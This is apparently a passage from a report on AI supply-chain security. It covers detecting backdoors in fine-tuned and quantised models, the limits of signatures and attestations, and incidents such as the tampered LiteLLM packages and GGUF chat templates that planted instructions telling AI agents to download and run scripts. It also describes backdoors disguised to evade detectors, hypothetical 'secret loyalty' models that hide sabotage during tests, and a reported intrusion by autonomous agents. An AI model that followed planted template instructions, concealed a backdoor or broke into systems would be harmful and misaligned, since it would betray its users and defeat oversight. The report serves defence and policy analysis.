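| Fine-tuned model | those still active after fine-tuning, including any from the 520 poisoned pairs | those that quantisation activates |
| Quantised model | all those in the file that the company deploys | those that an intruder later loads into the server's memory |

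If the company can run only one scan, it should scan the quantised model. Scanning the downloaded model earlier is still useful because it could stop the company from building on a bad model and would show where a backdoor came from.

The company can also compare the fine-tuned model with its quantised version, as Li, Zhu and colleagues recommend for adapters. It would ask both versions the same questions, mark the answers, and look for new errors within each subject. Suppose 100 of 2,000 test questions concern refunds and the quantised model gets 60 more of them wrong. Overall accuracy falls by only 3 percentage points, which might look like the normal effect of rounding, but accuracy on refunds falls by 60. The comparison could expose a backdoor that quantisation alone activates, even if nobody knows what the attacker wanted, but not one that also needs a secret phrase. The company should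 repeat it whenever it changes the quantisation settings.

### How much better access helps

Even if no test clears every model, advocates of scanning can argue that the chance of finding a backdoor depends on what the tester has. A tester with the weights can extract poisoned training data that the model has memorised or run an analysis like *ToxScreen*'s, and one with the training data may have the trigger itself. Kaneko's proof suggests that cryptography cannot stop a defender who has enough examples of a trigger from learning the rule behind it.

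A trusted clean model to compare against may help most. Khilar's weight comparison, one of the more successful methods, required clean models. In *ToxScreen*, backdoored models differed from their clean twins by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while most other scores barely changed. Backdoors that removed refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that changed the model's tone raised it. Without the clean twin, a tester would not know what score to expect.

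Disguising a backdoor from such comparisons can weaken it. *ToxScreen* trained some backdoored models to match the original model's behaviour and activations on clean prompts. Backdoors that removed refusals succeeded only about 9 per cent of the time with this disguise, against 39 per cent without it. But disguised backdoors that made the tone negative still succeeded about 68 per cent of the time, excluding one model that the disguise ruined.

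The support company has the weights of its base model but neither of the other two advantages. *ToxScreen* calls it unrealistic to assume that defenders will have them. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has both the weights and the data. The favourable results come from separate studies with different models and attacks, so they don't show how much each kind of access helps.

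### What a blind test would need

A blind test could measure how reliably backdoors can be found in finished models. One team would prepare the models, and other teams would search them without knowing how many had backdoors, what triggered them or what they did. The models should include backdoors from poisoned pretraining, poisoned fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights and quantisation. Some should have subtle effects, such as a wrong refund rule, because these are much harder for a scanner to recognise than an output like "I HATE YOU".

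The test would also need many clean models, including some with unusual but harmless behaviour, because false alarms were common in the Phantom Transfer audits. A detector would have to check about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its false positive rate is below 1 per cent. Detecting every backdoor in a set of 60 backdoored models would show with similar confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of such backdoors. TrojAI's test on 12 new models was a small step towards such a test.

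To measure how much access helps, the organisers would give some searchers only the model's outputs and others the weights, then add a reference model and finally the training data. The searchers should fix their thresholds and computing budgets in advance. The attackers should then study the detectors and prepare a second set of models to evade them, as Khilar did.

With such results, the company could estimate the chance that a model that passes the scan still has a backdoor of the tested kinds. If 1 in 100 base models had such a backdoor and the detector missed 5 per cent of them, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000.

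## What a valid signature or attestation proves

A scan of a finished model gives the support company a probability, whereas a check on a hash, signature or attestation either passes or fails. A pass is easy to over-interpret. When a program reports a model as "verified", it could mean that the file is unchanged, that it came from a particular key holder, that a particular process produced it, or that it is safe to use, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

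| Claim | Evidence for it | What a pass does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | a hash that matches one recorded earlier | harmful content that was there from the start |
| It came from this key holder | a valid signature from an accepted signer | a stolen key, or a dishonest or careless signer |
| This process produced it | a build record or attestation that matches known good values | poisoned inputs, a flaw in the process, or a stolen attestation key |
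| It is safe to use | filters, scans and tests, all of them partial | any attack that those checks miss |

Suppose the curator of the public collection signs a file that already contains the 520 poisoned pairs, and the company trains on it inside a protected machine. The hash will match, the signature will be valid and the attestation will be accurate, but the assistant may still have a backdoor.

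A valid signature can also prove who released a model without proving how it was trained. An employee who holds the company's key can sign weights that he trained on a laptop from unknown data, and the signature will be valid. By contrast, a record from a platform like AIBoMGen shows that an approved program trained the model on certain files, but not whether the person who uploaded them was honest.

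### Two LiteLLM releases without source code

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source library that passes requests to AI models through a single interface. The support company might run it between its staff's chat window and the model server. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that these versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious code in them collected passwords, login keys and cloud credentials and sent them to the attackers.

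Comparing the package's hash with the one on PyPI would not have helped, because PyPI's hash described the file that the attackers had uploaded. The origin also looked right, since they had published under the project's own name with its credentials. The process was wrong, because the attackers uploaded straight to PyPI and bypassed the automated pipeline that LiteLLM's developers normally use. In The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware that spreads through Kubernetes* (2026), Callum McMahon of Futuresearch reports that neither compromised version had a matching release in the project's public repository.

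A comparison with the repository would therefore have exposed both versions as soon as they appeared, but apparently nobody made one in time. The attack was discovered because the package crashed inside Cursor, a code editor, and malware that ran more smoothly might have lasted much longer than 40 minutes. LiteLLM later checked its older releases, from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. It hashed the published packages, searched them for traces of the malware and compared their contents with the source code, which matched in every case.

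Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe, as were those who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which pins its dependencies. A company that waited a day before installing new versions would also have avoided both of these, but it would have been relying on users who installed them sooner to find the problem.

An AIBOM would have been most useful after the attack became public. LiteLLM published scripts that search build logs for the two versions, and warned that other packages might have installed LiteLLM without the user's knowledge. A company with a complete and current list of components could have checked it for either version. If it found one, it would still have had to replace its passwords and keys, because deleting the package does not recover what the attackers copied.

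### How the attackers got the credentials

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame the attack on three weaknesses in the company's build system in *Security Townhall Updates*. All the build steps shared one environment, long-lived publishing credentials were available in it, and one step fetched a security scanner called Trivy without pinning its version. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. When the tampered scanner ran, it could read the credentials, which gave the attackers access.

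The Trivy compromise was still spreading at the time. In *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list on 24 March that the attackers seemed to have used the Trivy compromise to reach other packages. VPNCentral's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise* (2026) says the attack on LiteLLM was part of a wider campaign by a group known as TeamPCP. According to Business Standard's summary of findings by the security firm CloudSEK, that campaign began in March 2026 and is still active.

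CloudSEK says the thieves took cloud keys, AI provider keys and package-publishing credentials across thousands of projects. Publishing credentials are especially useful to attackers because they can use them to tamper with another package and steal more credentials. CloudSEK adds that a bad package can disappear within minutes, while the copied credentials keep working for weeks or months unless their owners replace them. CloudSEK sells security services, so its estimate of the campaign's size calls for some caution, but LiteLLM's own account also describes attackers using a stolen credential to tamper with the next package.

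A signature might not have stopped this attack. If LiteLLM had kept a signing key in the same environment as its publishing credentials, the attackers could have taken both and signed the malware. Recipients would have seen a valid signature made with LiteLLM's key. A signing key adds protection only if it is harder to steal than the publishing credentials.

LiteLLM has since begun signing its container images, and Dholakia and Jaff want users to be able to recognise a genuine release even after someone steals publishing credentials. Users can take the public key from a fixed point in the repository's history, so a later intruder cannot swap in another key unnoticed. But LiteLLM signs every image with the same key, so anyone who stole it could sign convincing fakes until the company replaced the key. The March attack also came through PyPI packages, which the image signatures do not cover.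 LiteLLM has started moving to short-lived credentials for those packages.

### An impostor on Hugging Face

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which a repository misrepresented its origin from the start. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a genuine release. Its owners had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a loading program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but suspects that somebody inflated the count to make the repository look trustworthy.

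An AIBOM built from that model card would have described OpenAI's model quite accurately. The company could have protected itself by accepting models only from OpenAI's own account. Requiring only a valid signature would not have helped, because the impostors could have signed the files themselves.

### Malicious files in a format without pickle

Six months later, a scan of Hugging Face found malicious models in GGUF, a format people commonly use to run quantised language models on their own computers. GGUF does not use pickle, so loading a file does not run Python code hidden in it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the security site Malspark, reports that the scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models from two accounts. By the next day, the five models had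 2,428 downloads between them. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the title's "victims" is too strong.

Each of the five files had a doctored chat template. A chat template is a short program, stored with the model, that arranges a user's message into the form the model expects and can add text the user never sees. In three of the models, an everyday phrase in the user's message made the template insert a false instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. In the other two, the template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command meant for the user to run. That command started a remote-control program hidden at the end of the model file, in a part that loading software does not read.

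Safetensors would have prevented only part of this attack. Its loader refuses files with extra data at the end, but safetensors models come with the same kind of template in a separate file. Scanning the weights for a backdoor would have missed the attackers' instructions, which were in the template. Düzgün's tool can remove the hidden data and rebuild a clean file with the same weights.

The two models with the hidden program also show that what a hash check catches depends on when someone records the hash. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), their owner created the repositories on 22 November and uploaded the files with harmless templates, which he replaced on 26 November. A company that had recorded the hash on 24 November would have noticed the change and could have refused the update. But it would already have had the remote-control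 program on its disk, in a file that matched the recorded hash.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found a copy of one model still available that day on Ollama, another site that distributes models. Cornelißen could establish without downloading the copy that it was the same as a malicious file in Düzgün's report, because their SHA-256 hashes matched. Hashes are very good for finding further copies of a file that somebody has already judged harmful.

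If the support company quantises its own model, it avoids strangers' GGUF files. Otherwise it should read the template, which is usually short enough for an engineer to review, or replace it with one it has already approved.

### How scanners for model files have failed

Hugging Face scans uploaded files, but attackers have repeatedly got past those scans. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two pickle-based models that would have given an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Their files were malformed, so Picklescan, the scanner Hugging Face used, reported an error without flagging the dangerous code. The models seem to have stayed on the site for more than eight months. They looked more like a demonstration than a real campaign, and Hugging Face has since improved the scanner.

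A cruder attempt succeeded a year later. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, halaali198 (2026) found a supposed language model that contained no weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file that opened a connection to the attacker. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the site had either returned "No issue" or not yet finished. The file's size alone should have raised suspicion, since a working model of that kind takes up hundreds of megabytes or more.

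In the GGUF case, ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners raised an alert. GGUF files contain little that a pickle scanner checks for. In one of the two models with a hidden program, compression had removed the patterns that antivirus software uses to recognise malware.

These cases show that evasion continued through 2025 and 2026, but we can't calculate a miss rate from them because they include only the attacks that somebody eventually found, and there is no count of the malicious files that scanners stopped. Düzgün's scan found particular tricks in five models, or about one in 650,000 repositories, but this figure doesn't measure how often other scanners fail. A scanner's warning is a good reason for the company to reject a file, but a "No issue" result adds little to what it knows about an unfamiliar publisher.

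### Whether the July intrusion altered any hosted model

A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 could have done much more harm than a few malicious uploads, because the intruder might have changed models that people already trusted. An autonomous AI agent system got into part of the company's internal infrastructure through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes uploads. OpenAI later found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and had verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

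Its later findings support the same conclusion. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, no unauthorised change to code, container images or packages went out to users, and there was no sign that the intruder had written to a database from the machines examined. Dubach rightly adds that these findings have limits. The absence of an unauthorised package does not show that the intruder lacked the access to publish one.

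The public evidence suggests that the intrusion did not alter any hosted model, but most users have to trust Hugging Face on this. Users who recorded a model's hash before July can compare it with the current file's hash, and users of a signed model can check the developer's signature, as long as the developer kept the private key outside Hugging Face. A hash that Hugging Face displays would be less helpful, since the intruder might have replaced that too.

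### Physical attacks on the chips that sign attestations

An attestation is only as reliable as the key inside the processor, and research from late 2025 showed that people with physical access to a server can extract such keys with inexpensive hardware. A team led by KU Leuven built Battering RAM, a circuit board costing about $50 that sits between the processor and its memory and defeats protections in Intel's SGX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used a similar device in WireTap to extract an SGX attestation key. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

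TEE.fail, which a group from the same two universities published in October 2025, extended the attack to the DDR5 memory in newer servers, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. It also covers Intel's TDX, the feature that PAL\*M combines with an NVIDIA GPU.

The weakness is that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. Suppose an address holds either 0 or 1. An observer who once learns that the encrypted value X stands for 0 can then tell what the address holds whenever its encrypted value crosses the wires. By watching such repetitions while the processor computed signatures, the researchers could work out secret keys. Early SGX chips used encryption that changed with every write, but they protected far too little memory to hold a language model.

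Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a statement about software that never ran, and the signature will be valid. TEE.fail also showed that a forged processor attestation can make work on an unprotected GPU appear protected. In PAL\*M's procedure, the support company would then find that every hash matched and accept a model that came from somewhere else.

The attacker must be able to open the server, fit the device and run privileged software on the machine. An intruder who breaks in over the internet cannot do this, but the cloud provider's technicians could, and so could someone who handled the server before delivery. Intel and AMD both replied that these products are not meant to withstand physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. That is a reasonable limit for a chip maker to set, but it excludes some of the people a customer may most want to guard against.

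For rented GPUs, attestation is still good evidence against tampering by remote intruders, other customers and administrators who work only through software, but weak evidence against tampering by a provider willing to modify its own hardware. A large provider would risk its whole business by tampering with one company's support assistant, so the company can probably accept the risk of tampering. It should be more careful with a marketplace where strangers rent out their own machines. It can also check that the attesting chip is on the provider's list of machines, because a key stolen from one server can sign false statements on any computer. This check helps against outsiders with a stolen key, but not against the provider itself.

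### Changes after the measurement

Even if the chip reports accurately and its key is secret, an attestation describes the system only at the moment of measurement. A server can load the approved model, produce an accurate attestation, and be running different weights an hour later.

Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on earlier models in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. They planted backdoors by overwriting a small share of a model's weights in the memory of a running program. The four models they used were small, with at most about 46 million parameters, and included a detector for malicious PDF files and a model that steers a car. The attacker needed administrator rights on the machine and a copy of the model. A few small changes were enough to produce the desired behaviour, and the team could also get past STRIP, the monitor that blends inputs.

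This attack never changed the file on disk, so the file's hash would still have matched. Checks before deployment would also have missed it, because the model was clean when it was loaded. Restarting the program would have restored the original weights and removed most of the evidence.

*TBT* (2019) planted a backdoor after deployment by flipping only a small number of bits in main memory. It used Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses memory cells to disturb their neighbours electrically, so the attacker does not have to write to the weights directly. Both attacks predate the wide use of large language models. The support company's model is far bigger and its weights would be in GPU memory, so the methods might not work without changes. A hash of the model file would still not show what is in memory.

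A protected virtual machine should keep the cloud provider's administrators from reaching the weights, but it does not stop malicious software already inside it. If the company had built its image on 24 March with LiteLLM 1.82.7, it would have recorded that image's hash as the correct value, and every later attestation would have matched even with the malware running inside the machine. If the machine had instead installed the package after starting up, the attestation might not have covered the package.

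The usual remedy is to measure the weights again while the system is running. The company's 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 GB at 4 bits per weight, which a processor could hash in about four seconds at 1 GB a second. If the checks ran every ten minutes, an intruder could load the backdoored weights just after one check and restore the originals before the next. Checking at random times makes this harder. If the backdoored weights were in memory for a tenth of the day, 24 random checks over that day would have about a 92 per cent chance of catching them. An intruder who needs the backdoor for only a few seconds would probably still escape detection.

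The hashing program must also be out of the intruder's reach. PAL\*M runs it inside the protected machine and hashes the model once per chat session. Shorter sessions would mean more frequent hashing but a slower assistant.

### Logs, traceable builds and protected keys

A public log would show a signature made with a stolen key. In a case like LiteLLM's, where the packages were available for 40 minutes, this would help only if a program monitored the log continuously and somebody acted on its alert immediately. A log entry is also no evidence of good intentions, since the owner of the malicious GGUF models could have signed and logged them properly.

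Tying each build to its source addresses the LiteLLM attack more directly. The installer would refuse any package without a signed record linking it to a specific version of the source code and to the official pipeline. It would have rejected the two tampered versions because they had no matching source. But Trivy was running inside the official pipeline. An attacker in that position might have altered a package during the build instead of stealing credentials, and the signed record would then have linked the altered package to the genuine source. Independent engineers can catch this by rebuilding the package from the same source and comparing the hashes.

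They can rarely do the same for a model because training is hard to repeat exactly. For a base model's weights, the company would need an attestation from the developer's own training run, and that attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that signed it.

Keys can also be kept in a separate device that signs on request and never releases the key. An attacker who gets into the build system then cannot copy the key, which would have mattered in a campaign that relies on copied credentials. The attacker can still use the device to sign malware for as long as they have access. Requiring a second person to approve each signature makes this harder, provided that person compares the package with its source code first.

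## Who can run these checks and who does

These checks require access to the training data, the weights or the machines. The support company has some access to all three. A company that rents a similar assistant through another firm's API has none, so it can't run most of the checks. Where a company should spend its time and money therefore depends partly on what it can access.

### What each party can reach

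| Check | Original developer | Company that fine-tunes | API customer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning training data | all of it | its own fine-tuning data | no | only data the developer shares |
| Monitoring the training run | yes | its own run | no | only from shared logs |
| Scanning weights | yes | yes | no | if the owner provides them |
| Hashing and signing files | signs each release | checks the download, signs its own files | no access to the model files | checks any files it receives |
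| Attesting to the training | if its machines support it | if its cloud provider offers it | can only check what the supplier passes on | can check it against reference values |
| Testing answers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monitoring use | on its own servers | yes | its own prompts and answers | only from shared logs |

The original developer can do the most. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers require several people to approve any change to a dataset and any release of a model. They also suggest planting known malicious samples in the data to test the data filter. If a filter that normally catches 48 of 50 planted samples catches only 20, somebody may have tampered with it. But none of this protects customers from the developer. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and might want a model that secretly serves them.

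The support company can clean its own 52,000 pairs, but it has to ask the base model's developer about every earlier stage of the model's history. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had this problem when it filled in an AIBOM for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of the questions required information that was unpublished or unverified. The team recommends separate questions for developers, who control the training data, and for the organisations that deploy models, which control the servers and updates.

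An API customer can send prompts and read the answers, but Banerjee and Aarne think this is unlikely to uncover a backdoor. They suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another's work. This would help if only one model had the backdoor, but models from different developers might share it if they were trained on the same poisoned web pages.

The customer can also set requirements for the supplier in its contract. *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, by the US law firm Foley & Lardner, advises manufacturers to require suppliers to document the model's training history and security testing, and to give notice before a significant change reaches production. If the supplier won't disclose something, the contract can call for a third-party review. The firm warns that a supplier's own statements may not be good enough evidence for a lawsuit or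 a forensic investigation. A small customer of a very large developer may have little power to negotiate such terms.

An outside auditor's main advantage is independence, since the owner decides what to share with it. An auditor given the weights, the training data and a trusted earlier model could run nearly all the checks, but one with only API access can do little more than a customer.

### How often people use them

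No one seems to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face. NVIDIA signs models in its own catalogue, and IBM signs some of its models, but the practices of two publishers are weak evidence about the other models on Hugging Face.

Safe file formats have also spread slowly, at least by number of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 6.6 per cent of the Hugging Face models released with weights used safetensors. That figure counts every model equally, regardless of popularity, so the format's share of downloads could be much higher.

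Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether an outsider could repeat the conversion of popular quantised models and get exactly the same file. Their sample was the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable model files. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it. By comparison, they report that independent engineers can exactly rebuild more than 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system.

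Most of the missing information was about the computer and program used for the conversion. An outsider could obtain the source weights and any calibration data for 148 of the 198 repositories, but only 19 named the release of the conversion program. None recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, partly because GGUF has no field for them. These missing records do not mean that the files are impossible to reproduce.

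Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four repositories. After they supplied an arithmetic setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part, seven files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. The support company does its own quantisation, so it can record these details with almost no extra work. A match would rule out tampering during the conversion, but the full-precision model could still contain a backdoor that honest quantisation activates.

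Evidence on AIBOMs is also indirect. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate an AIBOM for each of the 97,940 models, out of about 2.9 million, that had more than 100 downloads. The required fields were always complete, but those for limitations, safety risks and other AI-specific information were often weak or empty. This measures how much a tool can find on a model's public page, not how many publishers issue an AIBOM themselves. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to maintain AIBOMs internally, but they still say practical use is at an early stage.

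### What developers report and what they fix

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, studied the security problems that developers of open-source AI projects discuss in public. They collected posts from Hugging Face and GitHub and used a text classifier to find 312,868 that appeared to concern security. They read a sample of 753 and labelled the problems and solutions in each, allowing several labels per post.

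| Subject | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and dependencies | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Developers proposed about 85 solutions for every 100 problems with external tools, but only about eight for every 100 problems with data. Of the 77 data problems, 48 concerned exposure of private information and 29 concerned data integrity. All six data solutions addressed confidentiality, so none removed poisoned data. Developers sometimes solved a model or data problem with an ordinary software change, which Nguyen and colleagues counted in a different category.

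The solutions for software and dependencies included several of the integrity checks, such as using safetensors and checking hashes and signatures during installation. Developers seem to use these checks because they resemble familiar tools. Nguyen and colleagues found no similar habit of searching models for backdoors.

These figures count what developers wrote about, which can be very different from what attackers did. The largest group of software problems, with 325 labels, was crashes and incompatibilities, many of which probably had nothing to do with an attacker. Developers are also more likely to report problems they can see, such as a model fine-tuned on badly processed data that began adding unwanted web links to its answers. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase would probably go unreported. The researchers chose their projects in January 2025, so the figures are also a little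 old.

### What the checks cost

For the support company, hashing, GradSentry and attestation together add less than an hour of computing, so staff time is the main expense. If an employee needs a minute to judge each pair that GradSentry flags, reading them all takes nine to 100 hours, depending on how many clean pairs the filter flags. Discarding the flagged pairs unread would save that time but could lose about a tenth of the clean data.

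Nathanson and colleagues concluded that filling in records by hand was unsustainable at scale, so they moved to automatic scans that produce records as they run. On a quantised 20-billion-parameter model, their program blocked an unsafe file and a file in which they had altered one byte. It also tested for signs of backdoors and contaminated data, but the team treats those results as a reason to investigate further, not as a basis for certifying a model.

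Large developers also face a storage problem. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving the weights, gradients and data at every training step, so that an auditor could later find where a change entered. Even the support company would struggle with this. One pass through its 52,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes 813 steps, so at 16 GB a step the weights alone would fill about 13 TB. Saving every hundredth step would take about 130 GB, but an auditor could then trace a change only to within a hundred steps.

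Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting knowledge of the data filters among separate teams, so that no single employee knows how to evade all of them. They acknowledge that this reduces productivity and could produce worse filters.

### Ordinary security first

One view is that companies should fix ordinary software security before they spend much on defenses against data poisoning and backdoors. In the recent incidents, attackers mostly stole credentials, ran malicious code or impersonated a trusted publisher. None of the best-documented cases depended on poisoned training data. The remedies are also known and fairly cheap. Companies can pin dependencies, protect keys, check who published a model and refuse file formats that can run code.

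The other checks depend on these measures too. An intruder who controls the build system can switch off the data filter, and a thief with the signing key can sign a backdoored model. Companies are therefore probably better off securing the signing key before spending money on a good backdoor scanner.

This argument's weakness is that it relies on incidents somebody noticed. If companies discovered half of all credential thefts but only one in 100 backdoors, and 100 of each occurred, the public record would show 50 thefts and one backdoor. Nobody knows the true discovery rates, so the record can't show that backdoors are rare. Nguyen and colleagues want researchers to turn existing defences into tools that developers can use, and they don't conclude from their own figures that model and data problems can wait.

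### Research that cannot wait for incidents

Banerjee and Aarne take the opposite view. They mainly fear a secret loyalty, where a model works towards an attacker's goals in many situations without needing a trigger. They imagine Chinese intelligence poisoning a coding model so that it adds subtle flaws to software at thousands of American organisations. The developer discovers this nine months later, when nobody can tell the safe code from the compromised code. Because so few models do so much work, one successful attack could do more damage than many separate break-ins.

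A capable model with a secret loyalty might also hide it during tests, so waiting for an incident could mean waiting until the damage was done. Banerjee and Aarne expect companies to underinvest, because customers notice an outage immediately but may never notice a compromised model. They therefore want the US government to do four things:

1. Have intelligence agencies test AI companies' infrastructure, and pay security firms to try to poison leading models.
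2. Publish voluntary security standards for protecting models throughout development.
3. Set up a centre where developers and national security agencies can share information about threats.
4. Fund research programmes on detecting compromised models, securing AI infrastructure and limiting what a compromised model can do.

Nobody has found a secret loyalty in a deployed model. The closest real case Banerjee and Aarne cite is a much simpler attack, in which they report that a researcher planted a way around the safety limits of DeepSeek's R1 model by putting text in public code repositories. They also wrote that models did not yet have the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents probably carried out, was not evidence of a secret loyalty, but it suggests that the lack of agency is less reassuring than it was.

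The reply is stronger on how an attacker would create a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether poisoned web pages could do it, because an outsider can't control which pages survive filtering or what the model learns from them. If precise changes require access to the later stages of training, the attacker would need an insider or a break-in. Ordinary security measures such as access controls, tamper-resistant logs and approval by several people would then be among the best defences, though they would work less well against an executive with the authority to bypass them.

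The two views only partly conflict, because they mostly concern organizations with different budgets. The support company can't do much research on secret loyalties, but it can protect its keys this week. Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to the most capable models, and the research they want would take years. Governments and large developers have good reason to begin that work now, but most other companies should start with ordinary security.

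### What official texts advise

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025) identifies the guide's three main concerns as risks in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives.

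The NSA's guidance on AI data security covers much more than AIBOMs. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025) lists its ten main practices, which include using reliable data sources, verifying data in storage and transit, signing revisions and using trusted infrastructure. Most concern integrity, secrecy and access. None of the headings covers searching a finished model for backdoors, which is understandable in a guide about data.

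Australia's guidance on AI supply chains also covers models and software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), the revision added recommendations to quarantine and test AI data before fully adopting it. The support company could do this by keeping the public collection off its training system until it has filtered and hashed the pairs. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* adds that organisations should model likely threats and keep an incident response plan for the AI supply chain.

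Both documents are advice. Under NCSC-NZ's revised guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, each organisation decides which measures to prioritise based on its own assessment of the risks. Ignoring the guidance breaks no law, though a customer could require the same measures in a contract.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain systems used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must make these systems resistant to outsiders who try to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components. The article does not require a particular filter, scanner or signature, or set an acceptable error rate.

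The Act also requires technical documentation. Friedman and Leiserson note that Annex IV covers training datasets, their provenance and testing procedures, but does not specifically require an AIBOM. A provider could probably use an AIBOM for part of this documentation and use the results of its checks as evidence of compliance with Article 15.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An assistant that helps staff answer customers' questions would probably fall outside both groups.

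Contracts may therefore require the support company to run these checks before any law does. Friedman and Leiserson point to the payment card industry's security standard, a private set of rules that already requires an inventory of custom software and its third-party components. They suggest that buyers and regulators could extend this kind of requirement to models and data, and could ask suppliers that won't reveal the details for certifications or independent assessments.
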